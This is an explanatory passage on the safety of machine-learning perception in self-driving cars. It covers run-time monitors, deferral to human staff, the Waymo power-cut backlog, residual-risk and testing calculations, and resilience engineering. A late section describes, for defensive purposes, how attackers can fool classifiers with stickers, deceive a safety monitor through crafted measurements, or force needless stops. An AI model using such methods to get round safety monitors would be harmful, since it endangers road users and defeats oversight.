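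Even a rare fault in automatic emergency braking can now affect many people. Carmakers have met a commitment to fit it to nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

A stricter federal standard will require automatic emergency braking systems to avoid collisions in tests at increasing speeds. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports a November 2026 proposal to delay the standard for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Preliminary tests had shown that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. Carmakers cannot solve both problems by changing the braking threshold, because a more sensitive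 system also brakes unnecessarily more often. They need better detection or an earlier, gentler response.

### What each monitored condition should specify

Writing out Uber's rules in full makes several of the design's weaknesses easy to see. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026), a proposal for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor. The table applies this list to Uber's emergency rule and to the pedestrian example, whose values are illustrative.

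| What to specify | Uber's rule in 2018 | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The car can avoid tracked objects without emergency braking | The object beside the signpost will stay there |
| Signal and update rate | Object tracks from lidar, radar and cameras | Object's position, ten times a second |
| Threshold | Avoiding a collision needs more than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³ | Movement towards the car's path in three of the last five frames |
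| Response and deadline | Wait one second, then brake hard only if this prevents the collision; otherwise sound an alert and slow gradually | Slow gently at the first sign; full braking within 0.8 s of it if the threshold is met |
| Responsible authority | The operator, with no alert during the wait | The car's braking controller, without human approval |

In the Uber column, the response begins after a one-second delay, when barely more than a second may be available, and the system has not alerted the person who has the authority to act. In the pedestrian column, the 0.8-second deadline fits within the 1.2 seconds available at 30 metres. It would be too long at 23 metres, so the car would have to approach more slowly.

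The proposal includes no experiment showing that the list prevents accidents, and it leaves the values to the designer, but it adds two useful requirements. First, monitoring should cover gradual deterioration as well as sudden violations, because frequent interventions can reveal a shrinking safety margin even if none of them counts as a failure. Second, designers should specify what happens when a monitor fails, for example by using outdated information or issuing too many alerts, and keep critical protection on the machine itself in case a central or remote service stops working.

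## Handing the decision to a person

Instead of switching to a fallback, a system can ask a person for the answer. That person may be a doctor reading a scan, a driver behind the wheel or a member of staff in a remote control room. In the pedestrian example, the car could send its camera picture to a control room and ask whether the upright object is a person. The designer has to specify five steps:

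1. **Choosing the case.** The system selects the inputs that it will pass on.
2. **Presenting it.** The person receives the picture, a question and perhaps the classifier's own answer.
3. **Waiting.** The system does something safe until the reply arrives.
4. **Acting on the reply.** The system checks that the advice is safe to follow, then follows it.
5. **Acting without a reply.** After a set time, the system carries out a default action.

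Because of the third step, remote staff cannot make urgent decisions. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 139 metres in ten seconds, so advice that takes ten seconds would come too late to protect a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. The car has to slow down or stop by itself and contact remote staff afterwards.

The fourth step is difficult because people also make mistakes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that Waymo's remote staff advise its robotaxis without taking control of them. Seven companies told US Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office reported that an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. If a car needs to ask whether an object is a person, it cannot reliably tell when the answer is wrong. It can still follow rules that don't depend on the answer, such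 as never driving into occupied space.

### Learning which cases to pass on

The simplest way to choose cases is a fixed confidence threshold, like the one for withholding answers. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a strict version with a separate limit for each class. The method averages the network's output probabilities over its correct answers for a class, then measures how far each new output is from that average. The limit is the smallest distance at which the network made an error, and every answer at or beyond it goes to a person. A single error close to the average can therefore send many correct answers to a person. The paper tests the method on handwritten digits and small photographs, without human participants.

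A threshold of this kind ignores how well the person would do. In learning to defer, the system learns to pass on the cases that a person would handle better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the method in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). The training data need the correct answer for each example and also the answer that a person gave. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier is right about input x, h(x) the probability that the person is right, and c the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should ask when

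h(x) − m(x) > c.

If the person is equally accurate on every input, h is constant and the rule is to ask whenever the classifier's confidence is below a fixed threshold, h − c. The two methods differ when people find some cases harder than others. The table describes an imaginary set of 1,000 images, of which a person has time to check 100.

| Kind of image | Number | Classifier right | Person right |
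|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view in daylight | 800 | 99% | 97% |
| Dark clothes beside a post | 100 | 70% | 95% |
| Object in thick fog | 100 | 60% | 55% |

The classifier alone labels 922 images correctly. A confidence threshold sends the foggy images to a person because the classifier's confidence is lowest on them, but the person does even worse on these images, so the total falls to 917. Learning to defer instead sends the person the images with dark clothes, which raises the total to 947.

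The method can also hand over cases where the classifier is confident but wrong, if the training data contain enough similar errors. But it learns from the answers of particular people under particular conditions. If a less experienced person takes over, or the same person is tired, h(x) changes and the system may hand over the wrong cases.

### Studies with doctors and volunteers

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a form of learning to defer in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system, CoDoC, works alongside an existing diagnostic model. It uses past cases to learn the model scores at which clinicians were more reliable than the model. On British breast-screening data, CoDoC produced 25 percent fewer false positives than the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each image and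 a further opinion settles disagreements. It did so at the same rate of missed cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66 percent. The data recorded opinions that clinicians had formed during ordinary work, so the study could not show how they would behave if they received only the cases that the system passed on.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a simpler rule during live screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported its first results, from about 80,000 women randomly assigned to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, two radiologists read an image if its risk score was 10 out of 10, and one radiologist read the others. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group, and the AI group required 44 percent fewer readings. The radiologists also saw the AI's risk scores and its marks on suspicious areas,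 so the gain in detection cannot be attributed solely to the rule for choosing which images got two readers.

Telling people that the system is unsure can improve their accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge wildlife photographs that a system had deferred to them. They varied whether participants were told about the deferral and whether they saw the system's prediction. Accuracy improved significantly when participants knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction.

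The way a system words its doubt also affects people's decisions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. An impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. For the car, these results favour a message such as "Unidentified object: is this a person?" over "Static object: please confirm". Neither study tested trained staff working under time pressure.

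### Weaknesses of human supervision

In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) write that research on human-machine interaction shows human supervisors are often ineffective. They attribute this to dependence on the automation, fatigue, confusion about the system's mode, and loss of skill. Designers still often treat a human supervisor as the remedy for whatever the automation gets wrong.

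Experts can depend on a system's suggestions even when those suggestions are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists category suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions were wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category in 82 percent of cases when the suggestion was right, but in only 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

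People become fatigued when they watch for something that rarely happens, or when most alarms are false. If 85 percent of a monitor's flags are false alarms, the person reviewing them checks five or six correct labels for every wrong one, and may start approving them without looking closely. The NTSB found that the Uber operator in the Tempe crash had been looking at her phone instead of the road, and it criticised Uber for doing too little about operators who become complacent.

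Mode confusion occurs when a person misunderstands what the automation is doing. In 1992, an Air Inter airliner crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The most likely explanation is that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that interpreted the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent. A remote worker could make a similar mistake by assuming a car will wait for approval when it is already moving.

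People can also lose a skill they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), followed four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

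Kroll and Berzins consider these problems manageable if designers understand how they arise in each type of system. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion, for example by asking for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so staff might resist them or find ways around them.

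After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and added equipment to monitor the operator's attention. Both measures address fatigue, though neither guarantees that someone will react in time. The evidence on preventing loss of skill is weaker, because an hour-long experiment cannot show whether regular practice without the automation would preserve a skill for years.

### The San Francisco power cut

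Even attentive and skilled staff can answer only a limited number of questions at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

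Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars had no notable trouble at first, but at about 5 pm requests rose well above normal. Some cars stood at dark intersections because Waymo had designed them to wait for a reply. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Uncertainty triggered these requests, and Waymo's account doesn't show that a classifier had mislabelled a signal. Waymo says its cars correctly recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of situations, so many of the requests may have been to confirm classifications that were already correct.

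Waymo's vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. After more than 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself. Not all of these stops happened at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops as vehicles.

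*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

The backlog does not explain every blockage, because SFMTA records that a Waymo car was blocking traffic near the burning substation when firefighters arrived at 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, which suggests that suspending new rides did little for cars already stuck.

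Waymo's later account points to the backlog as the cause, though some experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Under SAE J3016, a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that level 3 may be the more appropriate classification for a car that waits by simply pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

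### How a queue grows

Suppose the cars in a fleet send 100 requests a minute and the staff can answer 80. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. A car that joins at that point waits 600 / 80 = 7.5 minutes for a reply. If the rate then falls to 60 requests a minute, the staff still need another half an hour to clear the queue.

The real situation can be worse, because a waiting car may block others, which then send their own requests for help. Pictures from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

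Answering urgent requests first helps the cars that need help most, but it doesn't shorten the queue. If 10 of the 100 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking an intersection, the staff can answer those almost immediately. The other cars then share the remaining 70 answers a minute, and their wait after half an hour rises to about 8.6 minutes.

Staffing based on averages works well when requests are independent. Suppose each of 4,000 cars has a 1 percent chance of sending a request in any given minute, so staff receive an average of 40 requests a minute. If the staff can handle 80 a minute and the cars' problems are unrelated, requests will exceed that capacity less than once a century on average.

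A power cut breaks this assumption because it gives many cars the same problem at the same time. If it raises the rate to 100 requests a minute for ten hours, the staff fall behind almost at once and stay behind. Yet the extra 36,000 requests add less than 0.2 percent to the year's total of about 21 million, so a manager who plans from the yearly average would hardly notice them.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). That may be plenty on a normal day, but the ratio does not show how many cars could need help during a blackout. The company said its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages and dated from its early deployment, when it had less need to plan for a large fleet sending the same request.

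### Changes after the outage

When many requests have the same cause, one person can also answer them together. For example, once someone confirms that a district has no power, every car there can use that information. Waymo says it now has a system for marking such an area, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the example above, an alert set for 160 waiting cars, which corresponds to a two-minute wait, would sound after eight minutes. A mistake in a shared answer affects every car in the area, so each car still has to check for cross traffic itself.

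SFCTA reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and described a new way of prioritising problems. Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its capacity, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the changes would be enough for a similar outage.

State regulators have since tightened the rules, but the documents cited here do not establish what caused the stoppages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official request, and report vehicles that become immobilised. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from the California Public Utilities Commission in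 the proceeding where Waymo filed its account, lists no section on the outage in its contents.

A state law that the governor approved in September 2026 deals with the queue more directly. From July 2028, companies will need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). The staffing duty has an exception for wider telecommunications failures outside the company's control, which an earthquake could easily cause, so cars still need a safe default for when no reply comes. Each company also calculates the maximum from its own hazard analysis and capacity planning, so the figure will be too low if the analysts overlook an event that makes the whole fleet request help at once.

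## How much risk remains

Monitors, fallbacks and remote staff all sometimes fail. Engineers therefore estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains after detection and response, and compare it with the most they can accept.

### A simple calculation

Suppose a car passes a pedestrian. Let e be the chance that the classifier makes a hazardous error, d the chance that the monitor detects it, and s the chance that the response then succeeds. The error leads to a dangerous outcome if the monitor misses it, or if the monitor catches it but the response fails. The chance of a dangerous outcome per encounter is therefore

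R = e × [(1 − d) + d × (1 − s)].

If e is 0.001, d is 95 percent and s is 99 percent, then R is 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 0.00006. That is one dangerous outcome in about 17,000 encounters. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 20 pedestrians a day would have about one dangerous outcome a day. Most would not end in a collision, because the pedestrian usually stays on the kerb.

The table keeps the error rate at 0.001 and varies the other two values.

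| Errors detected | Responses that succeed | Dangerous outcomes per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 60 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 51 |
| 99% | 99% | 20 |
| 100% | 99% | 10 |
| 48% | 99% | 525 |

Even perfect detection would leave 10 dangerous outcomes per million encounters, because one response in a hundred fails. At 95 percent detection, however, missed errors cause most of the dangerous outcomes, so improving the monitor reduces risk far more than improving the response.

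A detection rate of 95 percent is optimistic. The last row uses the rate from the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, in which three monitors together caught about 48 percent of the network's errors. The comparison is rough because that experiment used a different task and a strict definition of an error, but it shows how much the result depends on d.

The formula also leaves out harm from false alarms. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures a monitor's safety gain on a scale from −1 to 1, with negative values for monitors that make a system less safe. If the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of correct labels, and one needless response in 10,000 causes harm, false alarms add about 5 harmful events per million encounters. Engineers should count these events separately if they tend to be less severe than hitting a pedestrian.

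The error rate has to reflect how people will use the system. Dong and colleagues estimate the probability of misclassification for a random input, where each kind of input appears as often as it will in operation. Suppose a classifier makes hazardous errors in 0.05 percent of daytime encounters and 0.5 percent of night-time ones. If 10 percent of the test encounters are at night, the measured rate is about 0.1 percent. A taxi with 60 percent of its encounters at night will have a rate of 0.32 percent, more than three times as high.

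*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using an upper bound on the classifier's error rate instead of the measured rate. Engineers would use this bound in the hazard analysis and check that the resulting probability stays below a tolerable hazard rate. This would be stricter than current practice for ordinary software, since ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development and does not require an explicit estimate of how often software will fail. But Kaindl and Kramer concede that theoretical bounds for deep networks still differed from measured errors by orders of magnitude, so for now the estimate depends mainly on testing.

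### Different coverage for different errors

A single detection rate can hide a serious weakness. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) takes the chain from error to failure described by Avižienis and colleagues, applies it to machine learning, and traces it back to its causes. Gaps in the training data or limits of the model create a weakness, and a particular input, such as a person in an unusual posture, exposes it. Engineers can intervene during design or, with measures such as run-time monitors, during operation.

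Burton requires separate evidence for each class of error. Engineers have to show that the model meets a target for that class, and that the measures used during operation detect a sufficient share of the remaining errors (the diagnostic coverage). The table uses illustrative figures for 1,000 errors by a pedestrian detector to show why an average is not enough.

| Class of error | Errors | Detected | Diagnostic coverage |
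|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a person who is not there | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| Reports a person as something else | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Reports nothing where a person is standing | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All errors | 1,000 | 922 | 92% |

The monitor detects 92 percent of all errors but only 20 percent of missed people, the most dangerous errors. Burton warns that no measure may be effective against missed objects during operation, whereas filters can remove many false positives. The monitor can check a reported object to see whether it is a false positive, but it has to find a missed person by other means. In an example analysis, Burton suggests comparing the result with data from another sensor. For incorrect classification, the analysis lists only design-time measures, such as balanced training data.

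The lower the coverage, the fewer people the classifier may miss. Suppose the designer accepts one undetected missed person per million encounters. The classifier may then miss 100 people per million encounters with 99 percent coverage, but only 1.25 with 20 percent coverage. Burton therefore suggests training the model to miss fewer objects, even if this adds some sporadic false positives, which later filters can remove. Burton sets out what evidence engineers need but does not test the framework on a real detector.

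### Working back from a crash to an error limit

An average error rate also ignores the order in which errors occur. Missing a stopped vehicle in one frame does little harm, but missing it in thirty frames can cause a crash. MoSAFE, a method for analysing driving systems, derives limits on such sequences from the hazards they cause. In its main example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 54 km/h. It should begin braking gently, at 1 m/s², 117.5 metres away, and stop five metres behind the vehicle. The analysis has five steps:

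1. **Model the correct behaviour.** Equations describe the car's motion and its braking rule, and show that the car stops in time.
2. **Interrupt the braking.** The engineer calculates how long the car can fail to brake, in one or several intervals, before a crash becomes possible.
3. **Trace the interruption to its cause.** Working backwards through the planner and the tracker, the engineer finds which sequences of missed detections could produce it.
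4. **Set a limit.** The acceptable crash rate determines how often such a sequence may occur.
5. **Test the detector.** Engineers estimate how often the sequence occurs with different vehicles, roads and weather.

The table gives the results of the second step, assuming that the car speeds up where it can during the interruption and can brake at up to 8 m/s² once it detects the vehicle again.

| Total time without braking | Maximum impact speed | Worst possible severity |
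|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No crash | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 km/h | No injuries (S0) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 28 km/h | Light to moderate injuries (S1) |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 37 km/h | Severe injuries, probably survivable (S2) |
| More than 3.57 s | 54 km/h | Possibly fatal injuries (S3) |

At ten frames a second, the approach takes 150 frames, and a crash is impossible if the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of them. This limit is conservative because a tracker can fill short gaps in detection but never adds new ones.

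In the same example, suppose the designer accepts one crash from this cause per 100 million kilometres, and a car approaches a stopped vehicle once every 10 kilometres. To stay within that limit, the detector must produce 19 or more misses in no more than one of every 10 million approaches. This cautiously assumes that every such sequence ends in a crash. The calculation doesn't require engineers to know why the detector fails, which can be impossible to establish for a neural network.

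MoSAFE's developers tested it by deleting detections from a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. The analysis predicted that the system could safely miss up to 16 frames in a row. In 100 simulated runs for each number of missed frames tested, the car never crashed with 23, crashed in 17 percent of runs with 24, and crashed every time with 27. The prediction was therefore conservative, mainly because the simulated car accelerated less while detections were missing than the model assumed.

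The method suits cars in which conventional software plans the path from a list of detected objects. It does not work for a system that consists mainly of neural networks, because people can't interpret the internal values passed between the networks and so can't write limits for them.

### Errors that occur together

The simple formula works only if its probabilities apply to the errors that occur, and multiplying them as if they were independent can make a system look far safer than it is. One problem is that errors repeat from frame to frame. Suppose a detector misses a stopped vehicle in 5 percent of all frames, and 19 or more misses during a 150-frame approach are dangerous. If the misses are independent, this happens about once in 5,200 approaches. If the detector instead misses 5 percent of vehicles in every frame and the rest in none, the average error rate is the same, but the dangerous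 case occurs in one approach in 20.

The classifier and its monitor can also fail together. Both may have trouble detecting someone in a dark coat on a wet night, especially if engineers trained them on similar pictures. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that two channels can fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, because some demands are harder than others and a failure of one channel suggests that the demand was a hard one. Suppose that one demand in 100 is hard, and that each channel independently fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands, but both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the one in a million obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

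Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured this effect in neural networks that classify small pictures of letters, digits and objects. Even when the networks had different training data, designs and starting values, their errors had a correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means no linear relation. If two networks with that correlation each misclassify 10 of every 10,000 inputs, both are wrong on about 6, so the second network would be right on only about 40 percent of the first one's errors.

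Gottschalk and colleagues trained the networks to make uncorrelated errors, but this made each network less accurate. They also gave the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to match independent channels. These were preliminary experiments on simple tasks, and a camera and a radar on a real car may differ more than two views of a digit do.

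A second channel can be useful even if its failures are not independent of the first's. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight-control systems with differently designed channels have accumulated enormous operating experience, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that use this diversity. The exception they cite is a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. A poor algorithm for removing false spikes from sensor data caused the accident, and no differently designed software backed up that algorithm.

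They also prove that a simple product is valid in one special case, where the second channel is so simple that it may contain no relevant design faults at all. Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. If either channel can bring the system to a safe state, the chance that the system fails is at most

p_A × p_B.

The proof uses the conservative assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid because whether the simple channel's design contains a fault does not depend on how hard a particular demand is. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, whose main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and whose backup is hard-wired. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 percent chance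 that the backup's design is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, which brings back some of the difficulty. An assessor who finds poor work in one channel may also lose confidence in the other. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues deal with this dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two channels.

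Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to a complex channel with a simple monitor, as in some aircraft designs. A light beam that stops a robot when someone crosses it might qualify as possibly perfect, but a neural network that looks for pedestrians cannot, because its developers expect it to make errors.

### When a better controller makes the car less safe

A monitor's coverage also depends on the system it monitors. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car using camera images, and a separate monitor used lidar and conventional software to brake before a collision. They saved five versions of the network during training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios with varying traffic. They then replayed each drive with the monitor active in the last two seconds before a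 crash.

Here, coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, so it depends on both detection and a successful response. The table shows results for an earlier version of the network and the final one, averaged over four traffic levels.

| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 74% | 58% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

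The final version drove better without the monitor, but with the monitor active it crashed more often than the earlier version. Further training had removed many crashes that the monitor could prevent but slightly increased the number it could not. An engineer who measured coverage on the earlier version and applied that figure to the final one would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39 percent below the actual rate.

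The monitor used a different sensor and no machine learning, so the drop can't have come from a shared weakness in training data. Even designers who make the monitor as different as possible from the classifier therefore have to measure the monitor's coverage again whenever the classifier changes. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that each change to the learned component requires assessing the whole system together, which takes much more work than testing the parts separately.

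The simulated cars crashed about once every six kilometres even with the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their figures to apply to real vehicles. They set up the replay so the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, and every version crashed less often with the monitor than without it. The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is.

### How much testing can prove

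The safest way to avoid doubtful assumptions is to test the complete system and count its failures. But rare failures require an enormous number of tests. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For small p, that gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

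After 1,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Demonstrating the rate of 0.00006 from the first calculation takes about 50,000 encounters without a dangerous outcome. Demonstrating the limit in the MoSAFE example, one dangerous sequence in 10 million approaches, takes 30 million approaches without a dangerous sequence. A single failure during the test raises the required number of trials by more than half.

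The trials must also be independent. A test set of 60,000 frames may come from only 1,200 encounters, with 50 similar frames from each. Counting each frame as a trial gives an upper bound of 0.00005, but counting each encounter as a trial gives 0.0025.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how much driving it would take to prove directly that automated cars are safe. Germany had about four road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million. Automated cars would have to drive 750 million kilometres without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. One car driving nonstop at 50 km/h would need about 1,700 years, though a fleet of 1,000 would need less than two.

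Proving that the perception system alone is safe enough takes far more data. Gottschalk and colleagues assumed that people would expect automated cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers, and that perception errors may account for at most half of the remaining risk. On these assumptions, engineers would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, even if they used only one image for every ten metres driven. Labelling them would cost more than a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Several of the assumptions are rough. Measuring safety by injuries instead of deaths would reduce the amount of data about a hundredfold, but labelling it would still be very expensive.

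Engineers need about 3 million trials to show that a whole system fails at most once in a million demands. If the system has two channels that fail independently, each has to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and about 3,700 trials of each channel are enough to show this. But this saving depends on the channels failing independently, and the experiments with neural networks contradict that assumption. Terrosi and colleagues call the similar idea of measuring hazard rate and coverage separately "illusory" for the same kind of reason.

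Software updates make the problem worse, because failure-free kilometres are evidence only about the software version used to drive them. IEC 61508 allows engineers to use past operation as statistical evidence for existing software, but according to Kaindl and Kramer, the software must not have changed at all. Carmakers that retrain their classifiers every few months would have to restart the count each time or show why the old results still apply.

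### Why the calculation fails against an attacker

All these probabilities describe errors that occur by chance, but an attacker chooses the input, the place and the time, and can repeat whatever works. If someone finds a sticker that makes a classifier misread a particular stop sign, the error rate at that sign may be close to 100 percent, even if the average over all signs is one in a million. Every car with the same software may make the same error there, so the number of failures depends on how many cars pass and how often the attacker repeats the attack.

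Classifiers are still easy to fool in this way. The National Academies committee reported in 2025 that researchers had not achieved an accuracy much above 70 percent on images altered by an attacker in RobustBench, a standard benchmark. Mathematical methods can guarantee a correct label under some attacks, such as pixel changes below a fixed total size, but the committee found these guarantees highly restrictive, and the methods do not scale to large networks. The guarantees also don't cover every sticker or disguise that someone could place in front of a camera.

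An attacker may also deceive the monitor. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned control of mobile-phone networks, compares this with random monitor errors. For random errors, engineers can calculate a limit on the risk over a given period if they have measured the monitor's miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay. For attacks, the paper constructs two sequences of events that produce identical measurements. If only one requires the fallback, a monitor that relies on those measurements cannot choose correctly in both. The same failure would occur every time the attacker repeated the attack, so an average miss rate would not describe it.

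Attackers can also exploit the safeguards by provoking false alarms. If a car stops for every suspicious image, anyone with a suitable picture can block a road. Making the monitor more sensitive makes it harder to hide a pedestrian but easier to force a needless stop. Designers therefore have to examine what would happen if every attack of either kind succeeded.

Engineers cannot calculate how often a deliberate attack will produce a wrong label, so they should limit how much damage one can do. A car that drives slowly past a school will do less harm if someone has deceived its classifier, and a gentle first response to an alarm makes it harder for an attacker to cause a rear-end collision. A second sensor based on different physics also helps, because the attacker must deceive both.

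## Errors nobody foresaw and errors found in service

A calculation of residual risk leaves out errors that nobody foresaw. Resilience engineering studies how systems cope with such errors. Hollnagel (2010), a founder of the field, defines resilience as a system's ability to adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance, so that it can keep operating in both expected and unexpected conditions. The system usually includes people. For a self-driving car, these include the remote staff, the engineers who can change the software and the managers who can take the cars off the road.

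### Four abilities

Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities. The table applies them to the pedestrian classifier.

| Ability | What it deals with | In the pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | What is happening now | The car slows down for an object it cannot identify, even if no analyst listed that object |
| Monitor | What may soon become a problem | Staff track how often labels flip, by street and by weather |
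| Learn | What has already happened | Engineers study incidents and near misses |
| Anticipate | What may happen further ahead | Planners ask what a new city or a new type of scooter will do to the error rate |

In Hollnagel's view, a system that lacks any one of these abilities is not resilient. A company that handles incidents well but never learns from them will have the same incidents again. Herrera (2018), in *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience*, adds that learning should cover both what went well and what went badly. This matters for classifiers because most wrong labels do no harm. If a car mislabels a person but slows down for some other reason, nobody files a report, yet the recording contains an error that could injure someone next time.

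A classifier whose parameters stay fixed after training can't learn or anticipate anything, so the company that runs it has to do both.

### Brittleness and saturation

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) contrasts resilience with brittleness, a rapid collapse in performance when events push a system beyond what it can handle. Classifiers can be brittle in this way. The runway network that Dario and colleagues tested was wrong about four times as often under the heaviest noise as on ordinary images.

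Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, partly because staff compensate for the weaknesses. If remote staff routinely correct a particular type of robotaxi mistake, the company's safety record looks good until there are too few staff to keep up.

Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability of a system to stretch when a surprise takes it to its limits. For example, after a disaster with many casualties, a hospital emergency department changes its priorities and finds extra resources. A robotaxi company could call in more staff or stop taking new passengers. A system that has used up its capacity to respond is saturated, and one more event can make it collapse. Waymo's remote staff were saturated during the San Francisco power cut.

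Woods describes three ways in which organisations lose the ability to stretch:

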